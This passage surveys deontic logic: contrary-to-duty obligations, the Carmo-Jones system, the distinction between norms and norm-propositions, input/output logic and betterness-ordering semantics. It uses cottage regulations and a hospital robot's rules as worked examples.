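A programmer might prefer to treat the duty to kill gently as an exception that overrides the ban on killing, in the way that "penguins don't fly" overrides "birds fly". Prakken and Sergot show what is wrong with this by means of some regulations for holiday cottages:

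1. Cottages must not have fences.
2. Any fence that somebody does put up must be white.
3. A cottage by the sea may have a fence.

The third regulation is an exception to the first, while the second applies after a breach of it.

| Cottage | First regulation | Second regulation | Fine for having a fence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inland, white fence | violated | obeyed | yes |
| Inland, black fence | violated | violated | yes |
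| By the sea, white fence | does not apply | obeyed | no |

A program that lets the second regulation override the first will treat an inland cottage with a white fence like the one by the sea. The owner could then avoid the fine by painting the fence white. The murder case has the same structure, because a court can punish Smith for killing Jones even if he did it gently.

The objection affects solutions that rely on priorities or defaults. Daniel Bonevac, for example, avoids Chisholm's contradiction by letting factual detachment take precedence over deontic detachment when they conflict. The logic then no longer derives the man's duty to tell his neighbours, so it doesn't treat his silence as a violation. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* also escapes the puzzle, with norms that other conditions can pre-empt. Pre-emption may be enough for a program that only has to choose an action,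 but one that also assigns penalties needs a separate record of the breach.

### Adding times

Perhaps the conflicting duties hold at different times. Loewer and Belzer give the example of their own article, which they had a duty to finish by 1 August 1981 until the editor extended the deadline. Likewise, on Monday I ought to keep my promise to help my friend on Friday, and so ought not to be apologising on Saturday. After I fail to turn up, I ought to apologise. These claims are consistent if each O has a date.

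This works less well for Chisholm's story, because the man has to phone before he goes. When he decides whether to call, he can still go, so his failure is not yet settled and the restricted rule does not imply a duty not to call. In Loewer and Belzer's version, Arabella buys a train ticket and then calls her grandmother, so the failure comes before the call.

Even when the violation comes first, attaching times to obligations does not fully solve the problem. Prakken and Sergot imagine someone who ought to attend a neighbour's birthday party and, later, to pay taxes. If she misses the party, the futures that were ideal beforehand are no longer possible, and the logic needs a new set of ideal futures. All of them should include her paying her taxes, but the times alone do not guarantee this. The logic also needs a requirement that the new ideal futures resemble the old ones as closely as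 possible.

In some cases, the duties can't be separated by time. Another set of cottage regulations forbids dogs, forbids a warning sign if there is no dog, and requires a sign if there is a dog. Suppose there is a dog. All the duties hold at once and concern the same moment, so the logician has to decide whether present facts count as settled.

If the present is settled, the dog's presence can no longer be changed. The duty to have a sign becomes unconditional, but there cannot be a present duty to have no dog, because no available world fulfils it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves that the regulations and the dog's presence are inconsistent in many temporal logics of this kind, and that attaching the same date to every sentence does not remove the inconsistency. If the present is not settled, the regulations are consistent, but the duty to put up a sign stays conditional.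 Prakken and Sergot accept this outcome. They also read "if there is no dog, there must be no sign" as an ordinary conditional with factual detachment. Since there is a dog, that regulation requires nothing, and the owner owes a fine for the dog but not for the sign.

### Ideal and actual obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones, who have revised their logic several times since 1997, think that a solution should represent both conditionals in the same way. It should also handle timeless cases, record violations, avoid the pragmatic oddity, and yield an answer about what to do now as well as what would have been ideal. *Critical analysis of the Carmo-Jones system of Contrary-to-Duty obligations* (2010) lists five modal operators that they add to propositional logic. One is the conditional O(q|p). Two others express different kinds of necessity:

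- Something is actually fixed if nobody can change it given what the people involved have decided to do.
- Something is necessary in the stronger sense if it would be fixed whatever they decided.

The remaining two operators express actual and ideal obligation, and each corresponds to one kind of necessity. If O(q|p) holds, p is actually fixed, and q and ¬q are both actually possible, then q is actually obligatory. The rule for ideal obligation is the same, except that it uses the stronger necessity and its matching possibility.

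Suppose I have decided not to keep my promise to attend, though I still could. My absence is then actually fixed but not necessary. It follows that I ideally ought to keep the promise and not apologise, but that I actually ought to apologise. The no-conflict axiom does not apply to these two conclusions because they use different operators.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that only one of these obligations can guide my action, since I can't satisfy both. If the actual obligation guides me, I can exchange a duty to help my friend for a duty to apologize just by deciding not to help. This objection is especially serious for machines. If a robot's own plans count as fixed facts, a robot that has ruled out delivering a tablet will conclude that its actual obligation is to report the missing tablet, even though it could still deliver it. Designers could reduce this danger by treating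 only other people's decisions as fixed, although those are often reversible too.

There is also a problem in the conditions that determine which conditional obligations hold. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, derives an absurd result from three conditions in Carmo and Jones's 2022 system. In that system a context is a set of possible worlds, and the conditions govern what is obligatory in each context:

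- 5(b): Only the part of a proposition that lies inside the context matters.
- 5(e): What is obligatory in a context remains obligatory in any narrower context where it is still possible.
- 5(f): What is obligatory in each of two contexts is obligatory in their union.

James is taking an exam graded A, B, C, D or F, with A the best. Given that he gets A or B, his grade ought to be A. Given that he gets C or D, his grade ought to be C.

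1. "A or C" is obligatory given A or B, and also given C or D, by 5(b). In the first context it amounts to A, and in the second to C.
2. "A or C" is obligatory given A, B, C or D, by 5(f).
3. "A or C" is obligatory given B, C or D, by 5(e), since C is still possible.
4. C is obligatory given B, C or D, by 5(b), since A is no longer possible.

So if James misses the top grade but doesn't fail, he ought to get a C, even though he could get a B, which is better. Kjos-Hanssen calls this a limited form of deontic explosion, a term that more often means that a single conflict makes everything obligatory.

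The problem seems to lie in step 3. "A or C" was a reasonable requirement in the wider context only because A would satisfy it, and condition 5(e) preserves the requirement even when A is no longer possible. But the duty to pay taxes also depends on 5(e) to remain in force after the missed party, so the condition would be hard to give up.

Kjos-Hanssen proves a more drastic result about the 1997 system. Four of the five conditions 5(a) to 5(e) imply that once someone has violated a duty, everything still possible is obligatory. The argument resembles Ross's example of the letter. A duty to mail the letter becomes a duty to mail or burn it, which becomes a duty to burn it in the context where nobody mails it. With all five conditions and finitely many worlds, only three kinds of model remain. Either nothing is obligatory, or only what the context already guarantees is obligatory, or there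 is exactly one forbidden world and the only real duty is to avoid it. Kjos-Hanssen checked the results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

The 1997 conditions allow only one forbidden world, which is too few for the cottage example. The dog and the sign can each be present or absent, which gives four worlds, two of them with a dog. A duty to have no dog would have to exclude both of those, so the conditions cannot represent the first regulation, let alone what should happen after somebody breaks it.

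### Whether a broken duty still binds

Suppose the cottage owner asks an automated adviser whether the dog must go and whether there must be a sign. The answers depend on which logic the adviser uses, even though the regulations and the facts are the same.

| Logic | Must the dog go? | Must there be a sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted factual detachment | yes | yes |
| Deontic detachment, dog not settled | yes | no, there must be none |
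| Restricted factual detachment, dog settled | no, the duty has lapsed | yes |
| Sign rule overrides dog rule | no | yes |
| Prakken and Sergot | yes | only on the assumption that the dog stays |
| Carmo and Jones, owner has decided to keep the dog | ideally yes | actually yes, ideally no |

Each of these logics assumes something about what happens to a duty when someone breaks it. On the overriding model, breaking a duty can cancel it, while on restricted detachment the duty lasts until nobody can fulfil it any more. Prakken and Sergot's answer assumes that a wrongdoer's duties stay the same even if he is determined to continue, which most people would probably accept about murder.

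The logics also differ over whether "ought" concerns an ideal situation or the one that people are actually in. Kjos-Hanssen quotes a reviewer, Jaap Hage, who thought that deontic logic should handle both but that a single logic could hardly do so unless it kept them in separate parts. Different machines may also need different senses of "ought". A monitor that issues fines has to apply the rule against having the dog there, while a robot that puts up signs has to respond to the dog's presence.

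## Issuing a norm and stating that a norm exists

A council may create a duty by writing "there must be no dog" in its regulations for cottages. An automated adviser that consults those regulations may use the same words to answer a cottage owner's question, but it is only reporting that the duty exists.

"You may not park here" can be used to issue a norm or to state that one exists. An official making a parking rule forbids parking by saying it. A visitor who has read the sign says it to pass on information, and she may be wrong, since the rule may apply only on weekdays. People can object that the official's rule is foolish or that he has no authority to make it, but not that it is false.

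Von Wright discussed a similar sentence, "You may park your car in front of my house", in *Norms Language and Truth*, a chapter of his 1963 book *Norm and Action*. He credited the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius with first pointing out the ambiguity clearly, in 1941. A norm requires, permits or forbids something. A norm-proposition is the statement that a certain norm exists, and is true if that norm exists. The two invite different "why" questions. If the visitor is asked why nobody may park here, "because there is a rule" is a good answer, but it doesn't explain why the council forbids parking, which depends on the council's aims. One utterance can also both issue a norm and state that it exists, as when an officer reminds a soldier of an order and thereby repeats it.

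Von Wright thought it safe to say that prescriptions, the commands and permissions that an authority gives to someone, are neither true nor false. He left open whether moral principles are true or false, and doubted that they are prescriptions unless God issues them. Unlike a hospital's code of conduct, morality may have no author or date of issue.

The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin later distinguished two conceptions of norms. On the hyletic conception, as Guastini explains in *Two conceptions of norms*, a norm is the meaning of a prescriptive sentence, just as a proposition is the meaning of a descriptive one. On the expressive conception, a norm is a command, which is one of several things people can do with a proposition. They can assert that the door is shut, ask whether it is, or order it shut, all with the same content. If the expressive conception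 is right, there can be no logic of norms, because acts of commanding do not contradict or imply one another, but there can still be a logic of norm-propositions. Guastini argues that the two conceptions address different problems and so are not rivals, while Mañalich rejects both and treats norms as artifacts.

### A code with a gap and a conflict

Alchourrón argued in 1969 that norms and norm-propositions obey different logics. Åqvist's *Alchourrón and Bulygin on Deontic Logic and the Logic of Norm-Propositions* (2008) reconstructs Alchourrón's system using possible worlds. The system adds to deontic logic an operator, N, which means "it follows from what the authority has laid down that", so N(Op) is a report that the code requires p. N has no counterpart of the no-conflict axiom, because authorities sometimes lay down incompatible norms.

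With N in front, there are two places to put a "not":

- External negation, ¬N(Fp): the code does not forbid p.
- Internal negation, N(¬Fp): the code provides that p is not forbidden. This is the same as N(Pp), the code permits p.

Let N mean "there is a norm to the effect that" and F mean "it is forbidden that". Then ¬NFp means that no norm forbids p, which is weak permission, and N¬Fp means that a norm permits p, which is strong permission. Standard deontic logic (SDL) has no N, so the "not" can only go before F, and ¬Fp is by definition Pp, "p is permitted". SDL therefore cannot distinguish a set of norms that permits p from one that does not mention it.

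Suppose a hospital gives its robot four rules:

1. If medicine is due, the robot must enter the patient's room.
2. If the patient is asleep, the robot must not enter.
3. If the patient has called, the robot may enter.
4. The robot must keep a log.

Let e stand for "the robot enters", and assume that sleeping patients do not call. The table shows the result of applying the rules to each situation. Anything the code requires also counts as permitted.

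| Medicine | Patient | Does the code forbid entry? N(Fe) | Does the code permit entry? N(Pe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| due | asleep | yes, rule 2 | yes, rule 1 |
| due | has called | no | yes, rules 1 and 3 |
| due | awake, has not called | no | yes, rule 1 |
| not due | asleep | yes, rule 2 | no |
| not due | has called | no | yes, rule 3 |
| not due | awake, has not called | no | no |

The last row is a gap, where "the code does not forbid entry" is true but "the code permits entry" is false. The first row is a conflict, in which the code both requires and forbids entry. Writing those two rules as Oe and O¬e in SDL produces a contradiction, from which everything follows. The reports N(Oe) and N(O¬e), however, are both true. As McNamara and Prakken put Alchourrón's point, it should be possible to describe an inconsistent system of norms consistently.

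Åqvist's version keeps the reports consistent with each other, but it produces unwanted reports when the norms conflict. N covers everything that follows from what the authority has laid down, and inside N the operator O still obeys the no-conflict axiom. Once the authority has issued both Oe and O¬e, its norms imply a contradiction, and therefore every other sentence. The reports then include, for example, that the code requires the robot to burn the bed linen. A useful description of a faulty code needs a more restrictive way of drawing consequences from it.

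### Makinson's challenge

N(Op) raises a further difficulty, because Åqvist gives the Op inside it a truth value at each world, according to what happens in the ideal worlds. The logician David Makinson objected to this practice in a 1999 paper. He observed that most philosophers who thought about the matter held that norms are neither true nor false, yet deontic logicians went on assigning truth values to them and joining them with "and" and "not". Van der Torre and Hansen (2008), in *A Fundamental Problem of Deontic Logic*, quote his challenge "to explain how deontic logic is possible on a positivistic philosophy of norms", meaning one on which norms have no truth values. This challenge sharpens Jørgensen's dilemma, which is that inference seems to require sentences that can be true or false, although people evidently reason with commands.

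Van der Torre and Hansen answer by keeping the commands outside the logic and letting O report on them. Take a list of sentences that describe what the commands demand, such as "the robot keeps a log". There are several ways to decide when Op is true, and each yields different principles:

- If Op is true only when p itself is on the list, O has no special logic at all.
- If it is enough that a single item on the list implies p, the inheritance rule holds.
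- If several items may imply p together, then Op and Oq also imply O(p & q).
- If p need only follow from the list as a whole, tautologies are obligatory even when the list is empty.

The last option yields exactly SDL, provided that the list is consistent. The no-conflict axiom then amounts to assuming that whoever wrote the list made no incompatible demands. An error theorist can accept SDL on this reading, because Op means only that p follows from the list. She can even accept that tautologies are obligatory, since they follow from any list.

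This solution covers unconditional commands, but most of the hospital's rules begin with "if". Chisholm's story shows the problem with writing such rules as ordinary conditionals with the obligation operator O attached.

### Input/output logic

Makinson and Leendert van der Torre developed input/output logic for conditional norms. *What is Input/Output Logic?* (2007) represents a norm as an ordered pair (a, x), where a describes a condition and x describes what the norm requires under that condition. The pair is not a sentence, so it has no truth value and cannot be negated. Logic serves only as a "secretarial assistant" that prepares the facts before the norms are applied and unpacks the results.

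Let d stand for "medicine is due", s for "the patient is asleep" and l for "the robot keeps a log". The hospital's three duties form the code G:

- (d, e)
- (s, ¬e)
- (⊤, l), where ⊤ is a tautology, so that the norm always applies.

Rule 3 grants a permission and is not in G. The simplest operation, called simple-minded output, has the definition

out₁(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))).

Here A is the set of known facts, Cn(A) is everything that follows logically from them, and G(B) is the set of requirements x such that G contains a pair (a, x) whose condition a is in B. Suppose medicine is due and the patient is awake, so A contains d and ¬s.

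1. Cn(A) contains d, ¬s, every tautology and whatever else follows from the facts. It does not contain s.
2. The conditions of (d, e) and (⊤, l) are in that set, so the immediate output is e and l.
3. Cn adds the logical consequences of e and l, including e & l.

The robot must enter and keep a log. Makinson and van der Torre also give three rules that derive the same results step by step. Strengthening the input passes from (a, x) to (b, x) if b implies a. Conjoining the output passes from (a, x) and (a, y) to (a, x & y). Weakening the output passes from (a, x) to (a, y) if x implies y. The example then needs five lines:

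1. (d, e). This is in the code.
2. (d & ¬s, e). This follows from line 1 by strengthening the input.
3. (⊤, l). This is in the code.
4. (d & ¬s, l). This follows from line 3 by strengthening the input.
5. (d & ¬s, e & l). This follows from lines 2 and 4 by conjoining the output.

No line of the derivation is true or false. Parent, van der Torre and Sun (2015), in *Input/output logic*, therefore describe the semantics as "operational rather than truth-functional". Only a statement that someone makes using the result can be true or false. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, suggest that Ox is true if and only if x is in the output of the code under the facts. Under this definition, O expresses a norm-proposition.

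Facts do not automatically reappear in the output as obligations. The fact that medicine is due does not imply that it ought to be due. Ross's letter is still a problem because the rule that allows the output to be weakened is another form of the inheritance rule.

Simple-minded output is sometimes too weak. If the robot must leave the building in a fire and must also leave in a flood, an alarm that signals "fire or flood" produces no duty to leave, because neither condition follows from the facts. A stronger operation, out₂, allows reasoning by cases and does produce the duty. Another, out₃, lets requirements serve as new conditions, which is a form of deontic detachment. This can give the wrong result when several people are involved. Pigozzi and van der Torre repeat an example that Makinson credits to Sven Ove Hansson: John owes Peter $1000 and so must pay him, and if John pays, Peter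 must write a receipt. Under out₃, Peter must write the receipt even if John has not yet paid.

The operation out₄ combines reasoning by cases with the reuse of requirements, and van der Torre and Hansen show that this produces what they call ghostly contraposition. Suppose a robot must greet a patient if she is awake and dim the lights if she is asleep, and the only known fact is that the lights are not dimmed. If she is awake, the robot must greet her. If she is asleep, the lights ought to be dim, and because out₄ adds this requirement to the facts, this case contradicts the known fact and is ruled out. The robot must therefore greet her. But she may be asleep with the lights still bright because the robot failed to dim them, in which case the greeting will wake her.

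Makinson and van der Torre prove that out₄ reduces to ordinary logic if the facts may also pass into the output. The output is then whatever follows from the facts together with the norms, with each norm rewritten as a plain "if ... then" sentence. As a result, "the robot must enter if medicine is due" works exactly like "the robot enters if medicine is due".

### Faulty codes

None of these operations can handle the case of the sleeping patient whose medicine is due. The immediate output contains both e and ¬e, and Cn then adds every sentence, including the one about the bed linen. Makinson and van der Torre solve this by removing norms, keeping only the largest subsets of the code whose output is consistent with the facts. There are two here. The subset without rule 1 requires the robot to stay out and keep a log, and the subset without rule 2 requires it to enter and keep a log.

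This leaves a choice between the subsets. A cautious reasoner can accept only what all of them require, which here is the log. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) adopts this policy. A bolder reasoner can pick one subset, but needs another reason for choosing it, because the hospital has not ranked its rules.

The same method deals with duties that arise from a violation. Makinson and van der Torre adapt Prakken and Sergot's regulations so that a cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog, but must have both a fence and a warning sign if it has a dog. When there is a dog, the method drops the first regulation and requires the fence and the sign. If "no fence" and "no dog" were separate norms, however, "no fence" would survive in one subset of the norms and "a fence and a sign" in another. The method would then require only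 what the two subsets have in common, which is that there be either no fence or a sign. Makinson and van der Torre ask whether this dependence on wording is a virtue or a vice. It looks like a vice in a robot's code, since few people who draft rules expect that splitting a sentence in two will change its effect. Splitting every norm as far as possible in advance would make the results uniform, but Makinson and van der Torre say that this "looks suspiciously like hacking".

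It would be better to find the conflict before the robot reaches the ward. Since norms are neither true nor false, a code cannot be inconsistent in the usual sense, so Pigozzi and van der Torre look for a definition of a coherent code. The hospital's code passes some of the tests they consider:

| Test for coherence | Hospital code |
|---|---|
| The output is consistent when there are no facts | passes |
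| The output is consistent for each condition named in a norm, taken alone | passes |
| The output is consistent for every consistent combination of those conditions | fails when medicine is due and the patient is asleep |

An engineer who checks the rules one at a time will therefore miss the conflict. The third test finds it, but the number of combinations roughly doubles with each new condition. Programs can do much of this work. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) translates input/output reasoning into a form that standard propositional solvers can handle. It computes a finite set of formulas from which all the current obligations follow, so an agent in a new situation can get a list of its duties.

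The larger question behind Makinson's challenge is whether and how formal logic applies to normative reasoning. Goranko (2020) argues that nobody has definitively settled it, and notes that von Wright titled a paper "Is there a logic of norms?" forty years after he founded deontic logic.

### What a robot's O means

When engineers formalise a code that people have chosen, as Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello proposed, their formulas could be read as issuing norms or as stating that norms exist. An engineer who encodes the hospital's rules may be giving the robot orders, and on that reading her formulas are norms. But a theorem prover is supposed to derive true conclusions from true premises. "The code requires the robot to enter when medicine is due" can be true, while an order to enter cannot, at least if von Wright is right about prescriptions. The formulas in the prover therefore make more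 sense as reports of the code.

A considerable advantage of this reading is that realists, error theorists and non-cognitivists can agree that the hospital's code requires entry, just as they can agree on how a bishop moves in chess. An inspector can therefore check the robot's proofs without taking a position in metaethics.

However, a report of a code does not by itself tell anyone to act. A historian can prove that a duelling code required a gentleman to answer an insult with a challenge without intending to fight anyone. The robot will enter the room only if somebody adds an instruction to carry out whatever the prover finds obligatory. That instruction is a design decision, not a theorem of deontic logic. A proof that the code requires something also does not show that the hospital was right to adopt the code.

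The reading also affects which safeguards work. In the first row of the hospital table, the code both requires and forbids entry. A robot that reports faithfully on its code can prove that entry is permitted, because rule 1 requires it. Acting only on provable permissions is not enough, so the robot must also check that no prohibition applies. In the last row, it finds no permission and stays outside, which is sensible unless the patient is lying on the floor and cannot call for help.

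Van der Torre and Hansen compare two roles for a system that derives obligations. A judge hears the facts and decides what must be done, while an adviser says what the existing norms require. If a robot at a hospital ward door tells a visitor she may not come in, she needs to know which role it has. If it is only an adviser and has misread the rules, she has no duty to stay out. If the hospital has given it authority to decide who enters, its refusal may create a duty even where the written rules don't cover her case.

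Some engineers may want Oe to mean that the robot morally ought to enter. They then need the further premise that whatever the code requires is morally obligatory, or N(Op) → Op. This is a moral claim, and they cannot establish it by reading the code. In SDL, the premise also fails if there is a sleeping patient whose medicine is due. The code requires the robot both to enter and to stay out, so the premise would make both morally obligatory. The no-conflict axiom rules this out, so anyone who accepts the axiom must conclude that at least one of the hospital's rules is morally wrong about that case.

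## Ranking possible worlds from better to worse

Standard deontic logic (SDL) sorts possible worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Once somebody has broken a duty, every world still possible may be unacceptable, and SDL then gives no reason to prefer one to another. Bengt Hansson, David Lewis and others therefore replaced the two categories with a ranking of worlds from better to worse, called a betterness ordering. In a 1974 paper reprinted in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy*, Lewis (2000) gives the example of a robbery. You ought not to be robbed, so you ought not to be robbed and then helped. But given that you have been robbed, you ought to be helped, because the best worlds in which you are robbed are ones in which you are then helped.

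As before, O(q|p) is true when q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. The matching permission, P(q|p), is true when q holds in at least one of them.

An unconditional obligation, Op, depends on the best worlds. If every ranking has at least one best world and any two worlds are comparable, the best worlds can serve as SDL's acceptable worlds, and SDL's unconditional obligations stay the same. The ranking adds information about what ought to happen in the worlds below the best ones.

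### Chisholm's man on a ranking

In Chisholm's story, a man ought to go and help his neighbours but doesn't. Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, ranks the four possible worlds as follows, where h means that he goes and t means that he tells them he is coming.

| Rank | h (he goes) | t (he tells them) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | true | true |
| 2 | true | false |
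| 3 | false | false |
| 4 (worst) | false | true |

Each obligation in the story can be checked against the table:

- Oh is true because he goes in the best world of all.
- O(t|h) is true because he goes in worlds 1 and 2, and in the better of these he tells them.
- O(¬t|¬h) is true because he stays at home in worlds 3 and 4, and in the better of these he tells nobody.

The remaining sentence, ¬h, is true at worlds 3 and 4, so the whole story is consistent. Factual detachment fails at both worlds. It would let us infer O¬t from ¬h and O(¬t|¬h), but the man tells his neighbours in the best world, so Ot is true and O¬t is false. A duty also need not carry over to narrower circumstances, since Ot is true but O(t|¬h) is false.

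The story doesn't determine the whole ranking. Chisholm's sentences all stay true if worlds 2 and 3 swap places, but the swap changes what the man ought to do if he has told nobody. On Parent's ranking he ought to go, on the altered ranking he ought to stay at home, and if the two worlds tie, he may do either. A designer who ranks whole worlds therefore settles questions that the people who wrote the duties may never have considered.

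Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen suggested that the best worlds in bad circumstances are the ones that most resemble perfect worlds. Lewis doubted this, since a rotting lily may smell worse than a weed and still be more like a perfect lily. Chisholm's case supports Lewis. World 4 shares the phone call with world 1, while world 3 has neither the call nor the visit. Counting resemblances would put world 4 above world 3, so the man who stays at home would have to announce that he is coming.

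### When there is no best world

The limit assumption requires that whenever p is possible, at least one world is best among those where p holds. Suppose a benefactor can cure any finite number of sick people, and curing more is always better. Every world then has a better one, so none is best. Any statement is vacuously true in all the best worlds, so by this standard the benefactor ought to cure a million people and also ought to cure nobody.

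Lewis allowed for such endless sequences of better worlds by using a different truth condition. In his version, O(q|p) is true when some world where p and q hold is better than every world where p holds and q doesn't. The benefactor then ought to cure more than ten people, because a world with eleven cures is better than any world with ten or fewer. For the same reason, she ought to cure more than a million, and more than any other finite number. She can fulfil each of these obligations, but not all of them.

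Someone can accept the logic without believing that there is always a best world. Lewis showed that this belief, called the limit assumption, makes no further sentences valid. If a sentence is false somewhere in an infinite ranking, it is also false somewhere in a finite ranking of at most 2ⁿ worlds, where n is the number of its subsentences. A finite ranking of comparable worlds always has a best member, so no formula of the logic can express the limit assumption. Only people who define obligation by the best worlds need the assumption. Lewis's result also means that a program can test whether a sentence is valid by searching finitely many rankings.

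### Whether the ranking makes everyone a consequentialist

The truth condition for O looks very much like consequentialism, since it defines duty by what is best. *Dyadic obligations* (2024) traces the approach to the classical theory of rational choice, which also assumes that normative judgments come from maximising preferences. Heikki-Pekka Innala describes an ideal of neutrality, on which deontic logic should not rest on any thesis that rules out a tenable ethical position. The logic would violate this ideal if Kantians could not use it.

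Lewis said "nothing in particular about the nature, source, or justifiability" of the evaluations, so they could reflect how many duties people keep rather than how much well-being a world contains. In Chisholm's story, nobody breaks a duty in world 1. The man breaks one in world 2 by not announcing his visit, and one in world 3 by not going. In world 4 he breaks two, by staying at home and by falsely announcing a visit. Ranking the worlds by these totals puts world 1 at the top, worlds 2 and 3 level, and world 4 at the bottom, so all of Chisholm's sentences are still true.

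In this construction the duties explain the ranking. Consequentialists usually want the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* reports that E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross objected to the consequentialist explanation, arguing that if breaking promises is bad, that is only because it is wrong. They could still accept the truth condition for O, because it requires obligations and best worlds to match without specifying which explains the other.

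A more general reply is that many moral theories can be rewritten as rankings, which philosophers call "consequentializing" them. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's recipe of taking whatever features of an action are relevant under a theory and building them into the action's consequences. A theory that forbids breaking promises becomes a ranking on which worlds with broken promises are worse. If the ban is absolute, no amount of other good makes up for a broken promise. The recipe works because the "outcome" of an act is the entire world that would result, including the act itself. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that any plausible theory can be rewritten this way.

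Some people restate a moral theory as a ranking of outcomes without believing the resulting theory. The philosopher Seth Lazar, for instance, consequentializes his own deontological view in this way so that he can apply decision theory to it when information is incomplete. Similarly, an engineer who ranks worlds because her software requires a ranking does not thereby become a consequentialist.

### Moral theories that resist a single ranking

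Brown proves that the recipe has limits. He represents a moral theory by the options it counts as right for each agent in each finite choice. The right options are always the top of one complete ranking if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: the same options are right for any two agents who face the same choice.
- No moral dilemmas: in every choice, at least one option is right.
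- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, then y is never right when x is available.

An agent-neutral ranking cannot represent the view that you must not kill one person even to prevent someone else from killing two. Ranking worlds by how many duties are kept favors the single killing, because it breaks fewer duties than two killings. Treating each killing as extremely bad doesn't help, since two are still worse than one. Brown shows that the problem is general by comparing a world where only I violate a right with one where only you do. If each of us must avoid our own violations, I ought to choose the second world and you ought to choose the first, so no shared ranking fits us both.

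The usual remedy is to give each agent a separate ranking. Brown objects that there is then no single good for everyone to maximise, while Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that even agent-neutral value is consistent with such constraints. Deontic logicians need an O indexed to the agent, but they need not decide which theories count as consequentialist. Even an indexed O may not be enough, because if my ranking counts all my own killings, I ought to kill one person today to stop myself from killing two tomorrow. Many people who accept the constraint would also reject that conclusion.

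Acts beyond duty cause a different problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you must return a friend's car by noon, but buying your friend dinner too is beyond the call of duty. If only the best worlds are permissible, dinner cannot be both optional and better than no dinner. If the worlds with dinner are the best, dinner is obligatory. If they tie with the worlds without it, dinner is optional but no better than leaving it out.

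One way to relax this is to permit anything that is good enough. Suppose an option is right when it produces at least 80 percent as much well-being as the best alternative. Brown considers two choices of this kind:

| Available well-being | Minimum required | Right options |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 80 or 120 | 96 | 100 and 120 |
| 100, 80 or 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 |

The option worth 80 is wrong in one choice and right in the other, even though the option worth 100 is available in both. This violates dominance. An incomplete ranking can reproduce these verdicts if one world counts as better than another only when the difference is large enough. But then 100 is no longer better than 80, and the better act went beyond duty because of that comparison. In *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, Sven Ove Hansson (2002) keeps the comparison and instead proposes a different rule, that whatever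 is better than something permitted is also permitted. Dinner can then be better than merely returning the car, and both can be permissible.

### Incomparable worlds and dilemmas

Some worlds may not be comparable, in which case "best" can mean either optimal or maximal. An optimal world is at least as good as every alternative, while a maximal world has no better alternative. Suppose the only alternatives are a world where you keep a promise to Ann and a world where you keep one to Ben, and neither is at least as good as the other. Both worlds are then maximal, but neither is optimal. Under the maximality rule, either choice is permitted. Under the optimality rule, everything is vacuously obligatory because there are no optimal worlds.

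Brown argues for maximality. If he has promised to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral, you can complain if another sight is more impressive, but not if Stonehenge is merely incomparable with it. That seems right for permissions, although it has a side effect. Suppose a robot could do one of three things for a frightened patient:

- leave her alone and fetch her medicine;
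- stay with her, so that she gets no medicine;
- stay with her and call a nurse away from someone else to fetch it.

The robot can leave the patient to fetch her medicine, stay with her without it, or stay and call the nurse to bring it. Fetching the medicine is better than staying without it, but calling the nurse is incomparable with both. The maximal options, meaning those that no other option is better than, are therefore fetching the medicine and calling the nurse. She gets her medicine in both, so it is obligatory that she gets it. The robot may also stay, since it stays in one of them. But if it stays, the only options left are calling the nurse and staying without the medicine. These are incomparable, so both are maximal, and it is no longer obligatory that she gets her medicine. Parent uses a ranking of this shape to refute the principle that doing something permitted leaves one's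 other obligations unchanged. The principle does hold if the ranking is transitive and all worlds are comparable.

The promises to Ann and Ben might also be a genuine dilemma, in which the agent ought to keep each. The maximality rule cannot express this, because it only requires her to keep one or the other. Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, can express it by making Op true when there is a world where p holds and p also holds in every world at least as good. No other world is at least as good as the one where she keeps her promise to Ann, and the same is true of the one where she keeps her promise to Ben, so each promise is binding. The same ranking therefore gives a free choice under the maximality rule and a dilemma under Goble's condition. If all worlds are comparable with one another and the ranking is transitive, Goble's condition gives SDL again, and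 the dilemma disappears.

Martin Peterson proposes representing dilemmas with a cyclic ranking, in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Every option is then worse than some alternative, so none is right. This works for a theory that only classifies options as right or wrong. But in a logic that defines O (obligation) as what holds in all the best worlds, the lack of a best world makes everything obligatory, including all three options.

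### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

The rankings so far determine what ought to be the case, but a robot needs to know what it ought to do. A common proposal is that an agent ought to do something if it ought to be the case that the agent does it. John Horty's gambling example challenges this proposal. An agent has $5 and can keep it or bet it. If she bets, she ends up with either $10 or nothing. Assume that worlds where she has more money are better. In the best world she gambles and wins, so it ought to be the case that she gambles, and the proposal implies that she ought to gamble. But she cannot choose to win, and nothing in the example gives her a duty to bet.

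Horty's agency logic evaluates the actions she can choose. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, a survey, calls it Dominance Act Utilitarianism. Time branches into possible histories, each with a numerical value, and an action is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has chosen it. The agent's obligations follow in three steps:

1. One action is at least as good as another if, whatever the other agents do, every outcome it allows is at least as good as every outcome the other action allows. It dominates the other if the reverse is not also true.
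2. An action is optimal if no available action dominates it.
3. The agent ought to see to it that p if every optimal action guarantees p.

In the gambling case, betting can yield $10 or nothing, while keeping the money guarantees $5. Neither action is at least as good as the other, so both are optimal, and the agent has no obligation to bet or to refrain. This sense of dominance differs from Brown's, which concerns how a choice changes when other options are added or removed.

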